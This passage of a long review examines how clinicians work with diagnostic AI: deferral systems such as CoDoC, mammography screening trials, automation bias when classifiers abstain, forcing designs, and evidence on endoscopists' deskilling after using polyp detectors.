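A hospital with several experts also has to choose among them. Bary, Macq and Petit (2025), in *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, use prediction sets to make that choice. If the set contains one label, the system accepts it. If it contains pneumonia and atelectasis, the X-ray goes to the radiologist who has best told those two apart in the past, even if she is weaker on other diagnoses. In a test on skin lesions, the method used 840 labels from each expert, while the methods it was compared with used 8,000. However, the experts in that test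 were simulated, and when the only label in the set is wrong, the system still accepts it without an expert seeing the case.

### A deferral system tested on past records

Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues built a deferral system called CoDoC at Google and DeepMind and described it in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (2022). CoDoC works with an existing classifier and needs three facts about each past case: the classifier's score, the clinician's conclusion and whether the patient had the disease. It uses these to estimate whether the classifier or the clinician is more accurate at each score. Cancers are rare in screening, so the raw counts at any one score are unreliable, and CoDoC smooths them across neighbouring scores. The resulting rule typically sends the clinician the cases with intermediate scores.

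In Britain, two readers examine each mammogram and a third may settle disagreements. In a test on the records of 25,856 British women, CoDoC with this procedure as its fallback found 68.3% of cancers, compared with 67.6% for the procedure alone. It wrongly recalled 3.1% of the women without cancer, down from 3.9%, and the number of readings per woman fell from 2.1 to 0.7. The paper's summary gives a 25% reduction in false positives, though these rates imply about a fifth.

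Deferral does not improve every classifier. Dvijotham and colleagues applied CoDoC to five commercial programs that screen chest X-rays for tuberculosis, using records from Dhaka. With three of them, deferral raised the share of patients without tuberculosis who were correctly cleared by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points, and a radiologist had to read roughly one X-ray in three or four. With the two most accurate programs, it brought no gain. To test whether a better rule would have helped, the researchers let the rule use up to ten ranges of scores and fitted it to the answers for the test patients. Even with that advantage, it barely improved on the programs alone. A hospital could run the same check on its own records before adopting deferral.

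Other studies also report large reductions in experts' workload. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, a study of liver scarring, found that its combined system reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by 73.7% to 92.0%. The radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis and the model was better at recognising early scarring, and deferral depends on such differences. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022), in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, added a measure of the classifier's uncertainty to an existing deferral method. For fluid around the lung, the new method passed on 36% of patients instead of 69%, with the same score on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms.

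The British and Dhaka comparisons use opinions that clinicians had already recorded on an ordinary mix of cases. They assume that a radiologist reads a film the same way when she knows the classifier has passed it to her. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023), in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, call the research "purely theoretical" for a similar reason: it took place outside any working clinic.

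### Screening trials

A Spanish trial tested a version of deferral on women attending breast screening. According to AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, Esperanza Elías-Cabot of the Reina Sofía University Hospital in Córdoba and her colleagues enrolled 31,301 women. Every woman's mammogram went through two procedures in parallel, according to France's Institut National du Cancer. In one, two radiologists read it without AI. In the other, the software classed low-risk mammograms as normal without a human reading them, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. The second procedure cut the radiologists' workload by about 64%.

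OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that the two procedures together found 252 cancers. The standard procedure found 198, including 24 that the AI procedure missed, and the AI procedure found 228, including 54 that the standard procedure missed. Those 54 must have been on mammograms that radiologists read, because nobody could find a cancer on one that the software had already classed as normal. They were found because of the AI support, or perhaps because radiologists had fewer films to read. Of the 24 cancers that the AI procedure missed, the software had rated 11 as low risk, most of them subtle. Those 11 were missed as a direct result of letting the software decide alone, about one for every 2,800 women. These counts leave out any cancers that both procedures missed.

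The Swedish trial described at the start used a more cautious rule. The software assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists, so a person still read every one. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* reports that this reduced reading work by 44%. The researchers randomly assigned women to screening with or without AI, so they could also compare rates of interval cancers, which appear between screenings and include those that readers missed. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, which supports the claim that the AI procedure was no worse. The trial did not test removing the single reader as well.

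### What people do when the classifier gives no answer

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested whether people judge a case differently when they know that a model has passed it on. Participants had to say whether a photograph from an automatic camera in the Serengeti contained an animal. Under the deferral rule, people review every photograph whose model score falls between two cut-offs, which are chosen to give the highest overall accuracy without deferring more than a set share of photographs. If that share were 1%, people would review about 1,000 photographs a month instead of 109,000.

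The researchers then showed 198 online participants 80 deferred photographs each, with one of four messages. The last two figures in the table are calculated from the averages they report.

| Message above the photograph | Correct |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| The model deferred | 61.9% |
| The model's prediction | about 56% |
| Both | about 59% |

Participants did best when they knew that the model had deferred but did not see its prediction. Bondi and colleagues suggest that the message made them concentrate harder, although they did not measure how long people took. On its own, the prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 points where the model was right and lowered it by 8.7 where the model was wrong. It did harm overall because the experimenters had chosen the photographs so that the model was right on exactly half. Agarwal and colleagues similarly found that radiologists often did better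 without the AI's output when the AI was uncertain.

The experiment also shows that a human may add little on deferred cases. Volunteers who had labelled the whole collection earlier were right on 96% of photographs. The participants were right on 66.3% of the deferred photographs that the model classified correctly and on 50.5% of those it got wrong, which is no better than guessing. In normal use the model is right on 57.7% of the photographs it defers. With that mix, the participants would have been right on about 60%, roughly two percentage points more than the model alone. The same photographs were hard for both people and the model, so a person's overall accuracy is a poor guide to their accuracy on deferred cases.

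The participants were laypeople answering a yes-or-no question, whether a photograph had an animal in it. Hospital patients can have several conditions at once, and a classifier may give an answer for some and abstain on others. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) studied this with 259 clinicians, who decided how to treat patients with acute respiratory failure. The patients could have pneumonia, heart failure, COPD (a chronic lung disease), or any combination, and each condition has its own treatment.

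Each clinician saw three cases without AI and then six with it. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all the AI's predictions. For the other 134, the system withheld the wrong predictions and showed "the model defers to you" instead. These clinicians first had to confirm they understood that this message could appear whether or not the AI had predicted that the patient had the condition. The table covers only the conditions for which the system withheld, or would have withheld, a prediction.

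| What clinicians saw | Correct decisions | Unneeded treatments given | Needed treatments missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Wrong prediction | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Abstention | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Abstention removed the extra unneeded treatments that wrong advice had caused, but clinicians missed as many needed treatments as when the AI's advice was wrong. Jabbour and colleagues offer two explanations, either of which would make abstention a cause of these omission errors. Clinicians may have read the abstention as a sign that the condition was absent, despite the box they had ticked. Or the conditions with a visible prediction may have come to mind more easily, so that "heart failure: likely" drew attention away from pneumonia when the AI had abstained on it.

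The rise in missed treatments was statistically significant, but the fall in accuracy from 62% to 55% was not. The cases without AI always came first, so clinicians might have missed more treatments later in the survey because they were tired, whatever they were shown. The rise was almost the same in both groups, which is consistent with fatigue. A general shift towards treating less does not explain the rise well, because unneeded treatments did not fall under abstention. The order of the cases does not affect the comparison between the two randomised groups, which supports the claim that abstaining is better than showing a wrong prediction.

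The abstention was also unrealistically good, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold. As a result, about 89% of the withheld predictions were wrong. A real system would have to rely on its own uncertainty estimates, so it would withhold correct predictions more often and would still show confident wrong ones.

Familiarity with decision-support tools may help. Among clinicians who had used one before, missed treatments rose by only 2 points under abstention, against 13 points among the others. Jabbour and colleagues did not test this difference for significance, and the experienced group was also older and included more physicians. If later studies confirm the difference, training clinicians on what an abstention means would be an inexpensive remedy. Designers could also try hiding all the predictions for a patient whenever the classifier abstains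 on one of them, though this would withhold some correct advice.

### A caseload of hard cases

In the worked example, deferral depends on the expert being right on 80% of the uncertain films. She acquired that skill by reading all 1,000 films, but under deferral she reads only 300. Lisanne Bainbridge first set out this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), mainly for operators of industrial plants. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, including taking over when the automation cannot handle a situation. The operator then needs more skill than before but gets less practice. Bainbridge added that the first supervisors of an automated plant had learned by running it by hand, but their successors would not have. Trainee radiologists in a hospital that adopts deferral could similarly lack experience of reading the full range of films.

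It is unclear whether hard films are worse practice than ordinary ones. Specialists at referral hospitals see mostly difficult patients and may be excellent, but they probably learned on ordinary films first, and a radiologist has to know what normal lungs look like to recognise a faint abnormality. Radiologists may also learn less from each uncertain film, because its true diagnosis may be less likely to become clear later. Finding out how much skill people actually lose takes observation, as in the colonoscopy study in Poland.

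A hospital could protect her skill by also sending her some of the films the classifier is confident about. If she decides 100 of those 700 films, the expected number of correct answers falls by 7, because she is right on 88% of them and the classifier on 95%. The practice is worth that loss if it keeps her accuracy on the 300 uncertain films at least 2.4 points higher than it would otherwise be. If the classifier's answer stands unless a second reader confirms her objection, the loss could be smaller, and the hospital would find some of the confident errors that nobody sees at present. Sending her more films gives up part of the time saved, which was a main reason for adopting deferral.

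### Asking for the expert's answer first

If the radiologist must answer before she sees any advice, she still practises on every case and has her own judgement to compare with the classifier's. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function, a step at the moment of decision that interrupts a quick, habitual response and makes the person think. Checklists and compulsory pauses before a diagnosis are older medical examples.

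Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing designs with 199 online participants, who saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but in a quarter of the questions it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates. One forcing design asked people for their own answer first, one showed advice only on request, and one made people wait 30 seconds for it. Two other designs showed the advice and an explanation immediately, and one of these added the AI's percentage confidence whenever it was uncertain. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove.

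| Design | All questions | Questions on which the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Advice at once | 56% | 8% |
| Forcing designs | 57% | 27% |

The forcing designs restored much of the accuracy that people lost to wrong advice, but people without AI still did much better on those questions. Overall accuracy did not improve. The averages imply that when the advice was correct, people were right about 72% of the time if it appeared immediately and about 67% with the forcing designs, so the designs probably also made people follow good advice less often. A second opinion had a similar effect in the film-review experiment.

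The table pools three designs, and the experiment found no significant differences between them, so the result is weaker evidence for asking the expert first than it seems. A pause might work as well as a written answer. The two designs that gave advice immediately also did not differ significantly, so adding the confidence figure to the explanation brought no detectable benefit.

A wider review by Romeo and Conti (2025), *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reached similar conclusions from 35 experimental studies with 19,774 participants. They conclude that explanations may make a system more acceptable but often fail to improve decisions or reduce automation bias. They consider engagement more promising, because people who put more effort into verifying the AI's advice were less complacent about its mistakes. The review covers only part of the evidence because it left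 out conference papers, where researchers publish many experiments on human-AI interaction.

Romeo and Conti also describe an earlier review by Lyell and Coiera (2017), which found that people were more likely to trust automation unduly when its output was harder to verify. A hospital that wants radiologists to put more effort into checking should therefore also make checking easier, for example by automatically opening last month's film beside the new one. On a borderline film, there may be nothing further to consult, in which case the radiologist's extra effort can change little.

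### What asking first costs

The clearest drawback is the extra time. A 30-second wait on each of 60 films would add half an hour to a radiologist's day, unless she read each film while she waited. Asking her first also loses the time that deferral would save, since she has to judge every film herself. Buçinca and colleagues did not include decision time among their performance measures, so their results cannot show how much protection each extra minute gives.

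People may also dislike the design, though the evidence is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than immediate advice (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), but their ratings of trust, mental demand and willingness to use the system did not differ significantly. Participants who trusted and liked their system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A hospital that chose software based on its doctors' preferences could therefore end up with the version that protects patients less.

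The benefit also varied between people. Buçinca and colleagues measured how much participants enjoyed mental effort. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among those who enjoyed it more, but only from 3% to 6% among the others, a change that chance could explain. But the two groups improved by similar amounts, 21 and 17 points, at choosing the ingredient to remove. Radiologists may differ less from one another than online workers do, but a tired radiologist could well behave like someone who avoids mental effort.

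The last drawback is anchoring on one's own first answer. A radiologist who has typed "atelectasis" may look for reasons to keep it, and she may feel that changing the record would mean admitting an error. Romeo and Conti describe research on confirmation bias in which confident users relied too much on models whose output matched their own view and too little on models that could have corrected them. The participants in the logic-puzzle experiment all answered first, and they often kept a wrong answer when the right advice came with low confidence. But no group in that experiment saw the advice first, so it cannot show that answering first made participants more likely to keep their wrong answers.

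Earlier research that Buçinca and colleagues cite found that people made better decisions when they answered unassisted before seeing the AI's recommendation, which suggests that anchoring on that first answer need not outweigh the benefit. Experts who answer first can still be misled by bad advice, since the pathologists who made 38 harmful switches had all given their own estimates beforehand. To measure the anchoring, an experiment would have to randomly assign experts to answer before or after seeing the same advice, and compare how often each group accepted it when it was right.

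## Skill loss observed where automation is in use

Most of the experiments described so far lasted hours or weeks, too short to show how working with a classifier every day affects an expert's skill over time. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, where hospitals have used AI in routine work for several years and many already record how often their doctors find polyps.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

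During a colonoscopy, the doctor slowly withdraws the camera and inspects the bowel wall, mainly for adenomas, polyps that can turn into cancer and that the doctor can usually remove on the spot. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. It can't show what a doctor missed in a particular patient, but if two doctors see similar patients and one finds adenomas in 30% of them and the other in 20%, the second is probably missing some. Patients of doctors with higher rates get fewer cancers after a colonoscopy and die of them less often. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter in the journal *Endoscopy*, suggests that this is because the rate reflects how thoroughly a doctor inspects the bowel.

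*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined the records of four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced a polyp detector, which marks suspicious spots on the screen. The centres were taking part in a trial in which the detector switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so the same doctors kept doing some examinations without it. The researchers compared those examinations with ones from the three months before the detector arrived. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after its arrival, to give the doctors time to get used to it. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

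| Examinations | Number | At least one adenoma found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

The main comparison is between the first two rows, which cover the 1,443 examinations done without AI. The detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for the patients' age, sex and reason for referral, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before (odds ratio 0.69). If AI caused the whole fall, then in about six of every 100 patients examined without it, doctors missed adenomas they would have found a few months earlier.

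It is less clear how much this would harm patients. The doctors found 0.062 advanced adenomas, the ones most likely to become cancer, per examination before AI and 0.063 after. They found six cancers before and eight after. This is mildly reassuring, but advanced adenomas are rare enough that the study could have missed a fall of nearly half.

### Whether AI caused the fall

The study has no control group of centres that worked without AI over the same months. Switching AI on and off by date helps to compare AI-on with AI-off days in the same period, but not to compare the winter with the autumn before it. Anything else that changed between the two seasons could have lowered the rate.

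Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more diagnostic patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 after. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggests that busier doctors may have been more tired or had less time per patient. He adds that new technology often changes how a department works in other ways, which the study did not measure.

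The later patients were also younger than the earlier ones, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and more of them were men. Budzyń and colleagues point out that men have more adenomas, so the rate should have risen, but age mattered more than sex in this study. Adjusting for both changed the odds ratio only from 0.70 to 0.69. However, the adjustment divided patients only into those under 60 and those 60 or older, and the reason for referral was unknown for 37% of them. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks some differences between the patients probably remain. She also notes that the paper does not make clear whether all the later patients without AI came from the randomised schedule. An automatic switch makes it hard for doctors to save the AI for difficult patients, but the staff or bookings could still have differed between days with and without AI.

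The four centres also contributed oddly similar numbers of examinations before adopting AI: 197, 198, 199 and 201. This is unlikely if the researchers included every eligible examination over three months, as they report. If they instead took about 200 from each centre, the rise in caseload may be partly an artefact, and it would matter how they chose the 200.

The fall was also very uneven. The later rates in this table follow from the totals in the paper.

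| Centre | Before AI | After AI arrived, AI off | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 points |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 points |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 points |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 points |

Rates fell most at the two centres where they had started highest. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who find more have more to lose, but they also suggest regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually high result to be followed by a more ordinary one. A centre's rate over 200 examinations can easily be six percentage points above its long-run rate by chance. That could explain part of the drop at Centre 3, though probably not all of it.

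The detection rate of the five female endoscopists fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while that of the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could be due to chance. The five women account for roughly two-thirds of the missing detections. Subgroups this small are unreliable, but the decline could have had a local cause that affected a few doctors.

Results for individual doctors add little evidence because each doctor did few examinations, on average about 42 before AI was introduced and 34 after. Only four doctors had a higher rate afterwards, but with so few examinations a doctor's rate can easily change by ten percentage points in either direction by chance. Rajiv Bhuta, a gastroenterologist quoted by The Hospitalist, said that his own rate could vary by 8% or more by chance in so small a sample. He still called the overall result "certainly a signal".

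Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by an average of 8.1 points. If doctors had become worse only when the AI was off, their detection rate with AI on should have been at least the original 28.4%. It was 25.3%. The difference could be chance (adjusted odds ratio 0.80, confidence interval 0.63 to 1.02), but it suggests that something lowered the rate on days with and without AI, such as different patients, a heavier workload or a change in how the doctors looked at the bowel.

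If the doctors did get worse, many trials of AI in colonoscopy may have overstated its benefit. A trial at these four centres after AI arrived would have shown the rate rising from 22.4% without AI to 25.3% with it, even though both figures are below the doctors' rate before AI was introduced. Zhou replies that this claim is hard to support without checking, for each trial, whether the doctors in the comparison group had been using AI.

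### The letters and the authors' reply

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, argue that the fall is no reason to retreat from AI. They distinguish automation bias from what they call skill reallocation. When a tool reliably does part of a task, clinicians practise that part less and attend to other parts. An endoscopist with a polyp detector might scan each frame less closely and spend more effort on exposing hidden parts of the bowel wall or deciding what to do about a growth. They consider this harmless unless the hospital fails to preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong.

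They also overstate the evidence when they write that the Polish study shows such reallocation already happening. The study recorded what the doctors found, but not where their attention went. If the doctors had used the freed attention to expose more of the bowel, the detection rate on AI days should have gone up.

In a neighbouring letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov are more worried. They cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors using a polyp detector moved their eyes a shorter distance across the image and more often mistook normal bowel wall for a polyp. They fear that endoscopists wait for the software's marks instead of searching, and that trainees may never learn to search well. They also raise sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that are easy to overlook and can also lead to cancer, which the Polish study did not count towards its detection rate.

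In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe the study as hypothesis-generating and call for trials to test whether the effect is real. They agree that the loss could be larger for serrated lesions, since finding them takes more mental effort. The study has no result for these lesions, which are the closest this debate comes to difficult cases.

### Contrary results from Norway and Japan

Sánchez found direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI only in the Polish study. Two other colonoscopy studies looked for this effect and did not find it.

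*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before AI was introduced, while it was in use, and after it was removed. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. In the Norwegian study, the researchers counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, which they could do without needing a laboratory to confirm that the growth was an adenoma.

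| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, but they showed no clear gain or loss afterwards. Their raw rate rose to 36.3% in the last phase, but the adjusted odds ratio against the first phase was 1.03. Part of the raw rise occurred because three doctors with below-average rates did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase and so pulled the average down less. Among the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93, and its confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12 still allows a fall from 28.3% to about 23%.

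The Norwegian and Polish results could both be right. The Polish study measured unaided performance while doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian study measured it after the AI had been removed. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI. Averaging over a whole phase could also hide a brief dip. The experienced Norwegian doctors found no more with AI than without it, so they may never have come to rely on it. If the Polish doctors were missing mainly very small adenomas, a count of polyps of at least 5 mm would not show it.

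*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, by Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, covers a Japanese hospital where AI was installed in half the endoscopy rooms, so that examinations with and without AI took place during the same period, as in Poland. The study analysed 4,712 matched patients over three years, and *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) gives the number of endoscopists as 53. In rooms without AI, doctors who had started with a detection rate of 25% or more kept improving, and the others showed no significant change. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this reassuring but notes that the result comes from one hospital and that the team included developers of the AI system. The editorial also says that the fall in the Polish study was greatest among less experienced doctors, which is wrong because all 19 doctors in that study were highly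 experienced.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons. If the Japanese doctors would have improved faster without AI, it could have done some harm even if their rate held steady or rose.

The 2026 letter in *Endoscopy* interprets the Japanese data less favourably. Doctors found significantly more adenomas of 6 mm or larger without AI than with it, and they detected invasive cancer at more than twice the rate. The letter suggests that AI draws doctors' attention away from dangerous growths and towards trivial ones. If so, a doctor's adenoma detection rate could stay high while patients became less safe. But invasive cancers are usually harder to overlook than small adenomas, so such a large difference may also mean that the patients examined with and without AI still differed after matching.

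The Norwegian and Japanese results suggest that polyp detectors are unlikely to cause a large and lasting loss of skill in experienced doctors. They provide much less evidence about a temporary drop on days when the AI is off, which is what the Polish study reports.

### Lost ability, less effort or changed habits

If AI did cause the fall in adenoma detection in Poland, the doctors could have lost some of their ability to recognise adenomas. They could also have kept the ability but made less effort on days without AI, perhaps because an unaided examination had come to feel inferior. Or they could have changed how they look, for example by watching the middle of the screen and waiting for something to stand out, and kept doing so with the AI off.

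Budzyń and colleagues lean towards the explanation that over-reliance on AI leaves clinicians less motivated and less focused when they work without it. They cite a mammography study in which readers detected less when they expected AI support, which shows that expectation alone can lower performance. The eye-tracking experiment by Troya and colleagues fits a change in looking habits, but it recorded eye movements while the AI was on, so it can't show that the change persists afterwards. Osmani doubts that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months. This counts against lost ability, but not against reduced effort or changed looking habits.

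The explanations predict different results in tests that nobody has yet run on these doctors.

| Explanation | Polyps found in recorded videos when asked to concentrate | Inspection on AI-off days | Recovery after AI is removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost ability | Fewer than before | Same time, same search | Slow, with practice |
| Less effort | As many as before | Shorter | Almost immediate |
| Changed habits | Possibly fewer | Same time, narrower search | Gradual, faster with retraining |

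Testing doctors on recorded videos would show them all the same stretch of bowel, so their handling of the camera would not affect the results. Researchers could then find out whether a doctor fails to recognise adenomas or fails to bring them into view. The time spent withdrawing the camera would help identify reduced effort, but the Polish records did not include it. Tracking doctors' eyes on days when the AI is off, before and after a period of use, would test for a change in habits.

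An adenoma missed on a day without AI is equally dangerous to the patient whether the doctor has lost skill or is making less effort, but the remedy depends on the cause. A doctor who is making less effort may need only a reminder that her results count, while one who has lost skill needs practice with feedback.

### Accountants and pilots

A study of accountants covers a much longer exposure to automation. According to Scientific American, Tapani Rinta-Kahila and his colleagues reported in 2018 on accountants who had used an automated accounting system that didn't use AI for more than a decade. By the time they lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Reduced effort is a poor explanation, because an accountant who has forgotten the steps of a procedure can't recover them by concentrating.

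This makes true loss of knowledge plausible after years of disuse, but the case is only loosely comparable to medicine. The accounting system did its users' tasks for them, whereas an endoscopist with a polyp detector still steers the camera, watches the screen and decides what each marked spot is, so she keeps practising most of the skill. A classifier that defers the hard films to a radiologist is closer to the accounting system, because it decides the easy ones itself and the radiologist never sees them.

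Aviation is the other common comparison. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann as evidence that heavy automation has reduced pilots' manual skills. Flying also requires cognitive skills, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position and noticing that an instrument has failed, and a pilot could lose one kind of skill while keeping the other. Colonoscopy similarly requires both handling the camera and recognising what it shows. Polyp detectors help only with recognition, so evidence about pilots' manual skills is weak support for a claim that endoscopists become worse at recognising polyps.

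Most US physicians and nurses in a 2026 survey feared losing skills. The survey did not measure their performance, so it is evidence only of worry. News coverage of the Polish study may have contributed to the result.

### Scheduled practice without the aid

The usual proposal is for experts to work without the aid at set times. van de Sande and colleagues recommend periods of routine work or simulation with the AI switched off, and separate records of how well doctors perform with and without it. Levartovsky and Kopylov want similar sessions for trainees, along with teaching on serrated lesions and formal competence tests.

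Switching the AI off from time to time may not be enough to prevent skill loss. In the months after AI arrived, the Polish doctors did 47% of the examinations in the study without it, far more than most hospitals would schedule. If AI caused the fall, that much unaided work did not prevent it. The Japanese hospital also had AI in only half its rooms and saw no decline, but there was no comparison hospital with AI in every room, so we can't tell whether the unaided work was the reason. Practice might help more if doctors were shown what they missed, for example by looking for adenomas in recorded examinations where the answers are known.

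Recorded examinations would also avoid a risk to patients. If AI raises the detection rate by 8 points, the average in the randomised trials, a doctor who examines 100 patients without it for practice will miss adenomas in about eight patients in whom they would have found them with AI. The real number may be lower, because many observational studies have found no benefit from AI. In a three-month trial at Zhou's hospital, the detection rate was 40.1% with AI and 41.8% without it, and the unit stopped using the system.

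The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy asks hospitals to monitor measures such as the adenoma detection rate before, during and after they introduce AI, and to consider withdrawing the AI if they see unwanted effects. Its position statement by Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, does not call for scheduled unaided practice, but it does say that a period without AI may be necessary to judge fairly how AI influences doctors. These recommendations rest on expert opinion because the society found too few prospective studies to grade the evidence.

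Monitoring is sensible but slow. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, a hospital would need about 820 unaided examinations before AI and another 820 after. A department might manage that in a year or so. One endoscopist who did as many unaided examinations as those in the Polish study would need several years, and by then her patients and equipment would also have changed.

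Trainees are a separate concern because they are still acquiring the skills that experts risk losing. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, conclude that training with AI improved trainees' later colonoscopies, but they compared only six endoscopists. Randomised studies of learning are better suited to testing how AI affects trainees' skills.

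### Systems that showed no uncertainty

The Polish detector marked a target on the screen, and the Norwegian one drew a box and played a sound. Neither study mentions a confidence score or any other display of uncertainty, and neither does the description of the accounting software. These observations therefore can't show whether displaying uncertainty would have slowed a loss of skill or made it worse.

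van de Sande and colleagues recommend interfaces that expose uncertainty, along with practice without AI, but offer no evidence that such interfaces preserve skill. There is a reason to doubt that a confidence score would help much with detection. It would appear beside a spot that the software has already marked. A doctor who sees "40%" next to a fold gets practice at judging that fold, but none at finding the adenoma that the software left unmarked. The Polish fall consisted of patients in whom the doctor found no adenoma at all, on days when there would have been no score on the screen.

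A more useful display might show uncertainty about which parts of the bowel wall the camera has covered. Levartovsky and Kopylov complain that current devices don't warn the doctor when the bowel wall is poorly exposed or the withdrawal is too fast. Such a warning would make her search again herself, and searching is the skill at risk. But she could also come to rely on the warning and inspect less carefully when it didn't appear.

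A direct test would randomly assign endoscopists to AI marks alone, AI marks with a display of uncertainty, or no AI, and compare their unaided detection rates after several months. It would need well over 820 examinations per group to detect a difference as large as the Polish one, because results from the same doctor tend to be similar. For radiologists and pathologists, a similar test could have all groups read the same images with the classifier off, including enough borderline and complex cases to report those results separately.

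## Experiments on what people learn and retain when advised

Researchers can't easily tell from hospital records whether AI causes a loss of skill, because other things change at the same time, as they did at the Polish colonoscopy centres. They can avoid this problem with experiments that randomly assign people to practise with or without advice and then test everyone without it. Most of these experiments have used laypeople or students, so they are better evidence about learning a skill than about losing one.

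### How to isolate skill

*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) sets out such a design for fact-checking tools, and it works equally well for classifiers. The final test uses new cases, so that people can't just remember the answers, and comes after a delay, so that it measures more than a short-lived effect. One comparison group practises unaided, and another spends the time on something unrelated. In this invented example, trainees who all start at 60% read films for a month and take an unaided test a month later.

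| Practice | Correct during practice | Correct unaided, a month later |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 60% |
| With a classifier | 85% | 66% |
| Unaided, with feedback | 70% | 74% |

The classifier group improved, but by 8 points less than the group that practised unaided. This is not deskilling, because nobody lost a skill, but it is never-skilling if a trainee needs 74% to work safely alone. The gap between 85% and 66% mainly shows how much the classifier helps while it is on. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education*, a scoping review, describes a study in which trainees diagnosed 55% of brain scans correctly with AI and 30% without it, and presents this as a sign of educational potential. But better results with the AI on don't show that the trainees learned anything.

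*Verification Learning Theory* (2026) proposes testing people months after practice and letting them withhold judgement when the evidence is insufficient. Withholding judgement would suit borderline films, where the best response may be to order another test.

### Explanations without a recommendation

*Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) reports three experiments in which 740 people judged which of two meals contained more of a nutrient. Each question depended on one fact, such as that avocados are high in fat. Each fact came up in three questions, with different meals each time. Participants answered the first and third questions unaided, and the second with some form of help.

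The researchers measured learning as the share of the possible improvement that people achieved between the first and third questions. Someone who went from 60% to 70% would score 0.25, because they gained 10 of the 40 points they could have gained. The last column shows learning on facts for which people were told only whether their answer was right.

| Help from the AI | Learning | Learning with "right" or "wrong" only |
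|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Own answer first, then both | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Explanation without a recommendation | 0.34 | 0.14 |

All three forms of help improved people's answers at the time, but only the explanation without a recommendation produced significantly more learning than simple feedback. People learned well (0.32 to 0.35) when they read the same explanations as feedback after answering, so the explanations were informative enough to learn from. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that a recommendation lets people act without working through the explanation.

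Asking the expert first can reduce over-reliance, but in the second row's experiment it produced no measurable learning. Participants may have thought harder about their own answers without thinking much about the AI's reasons.

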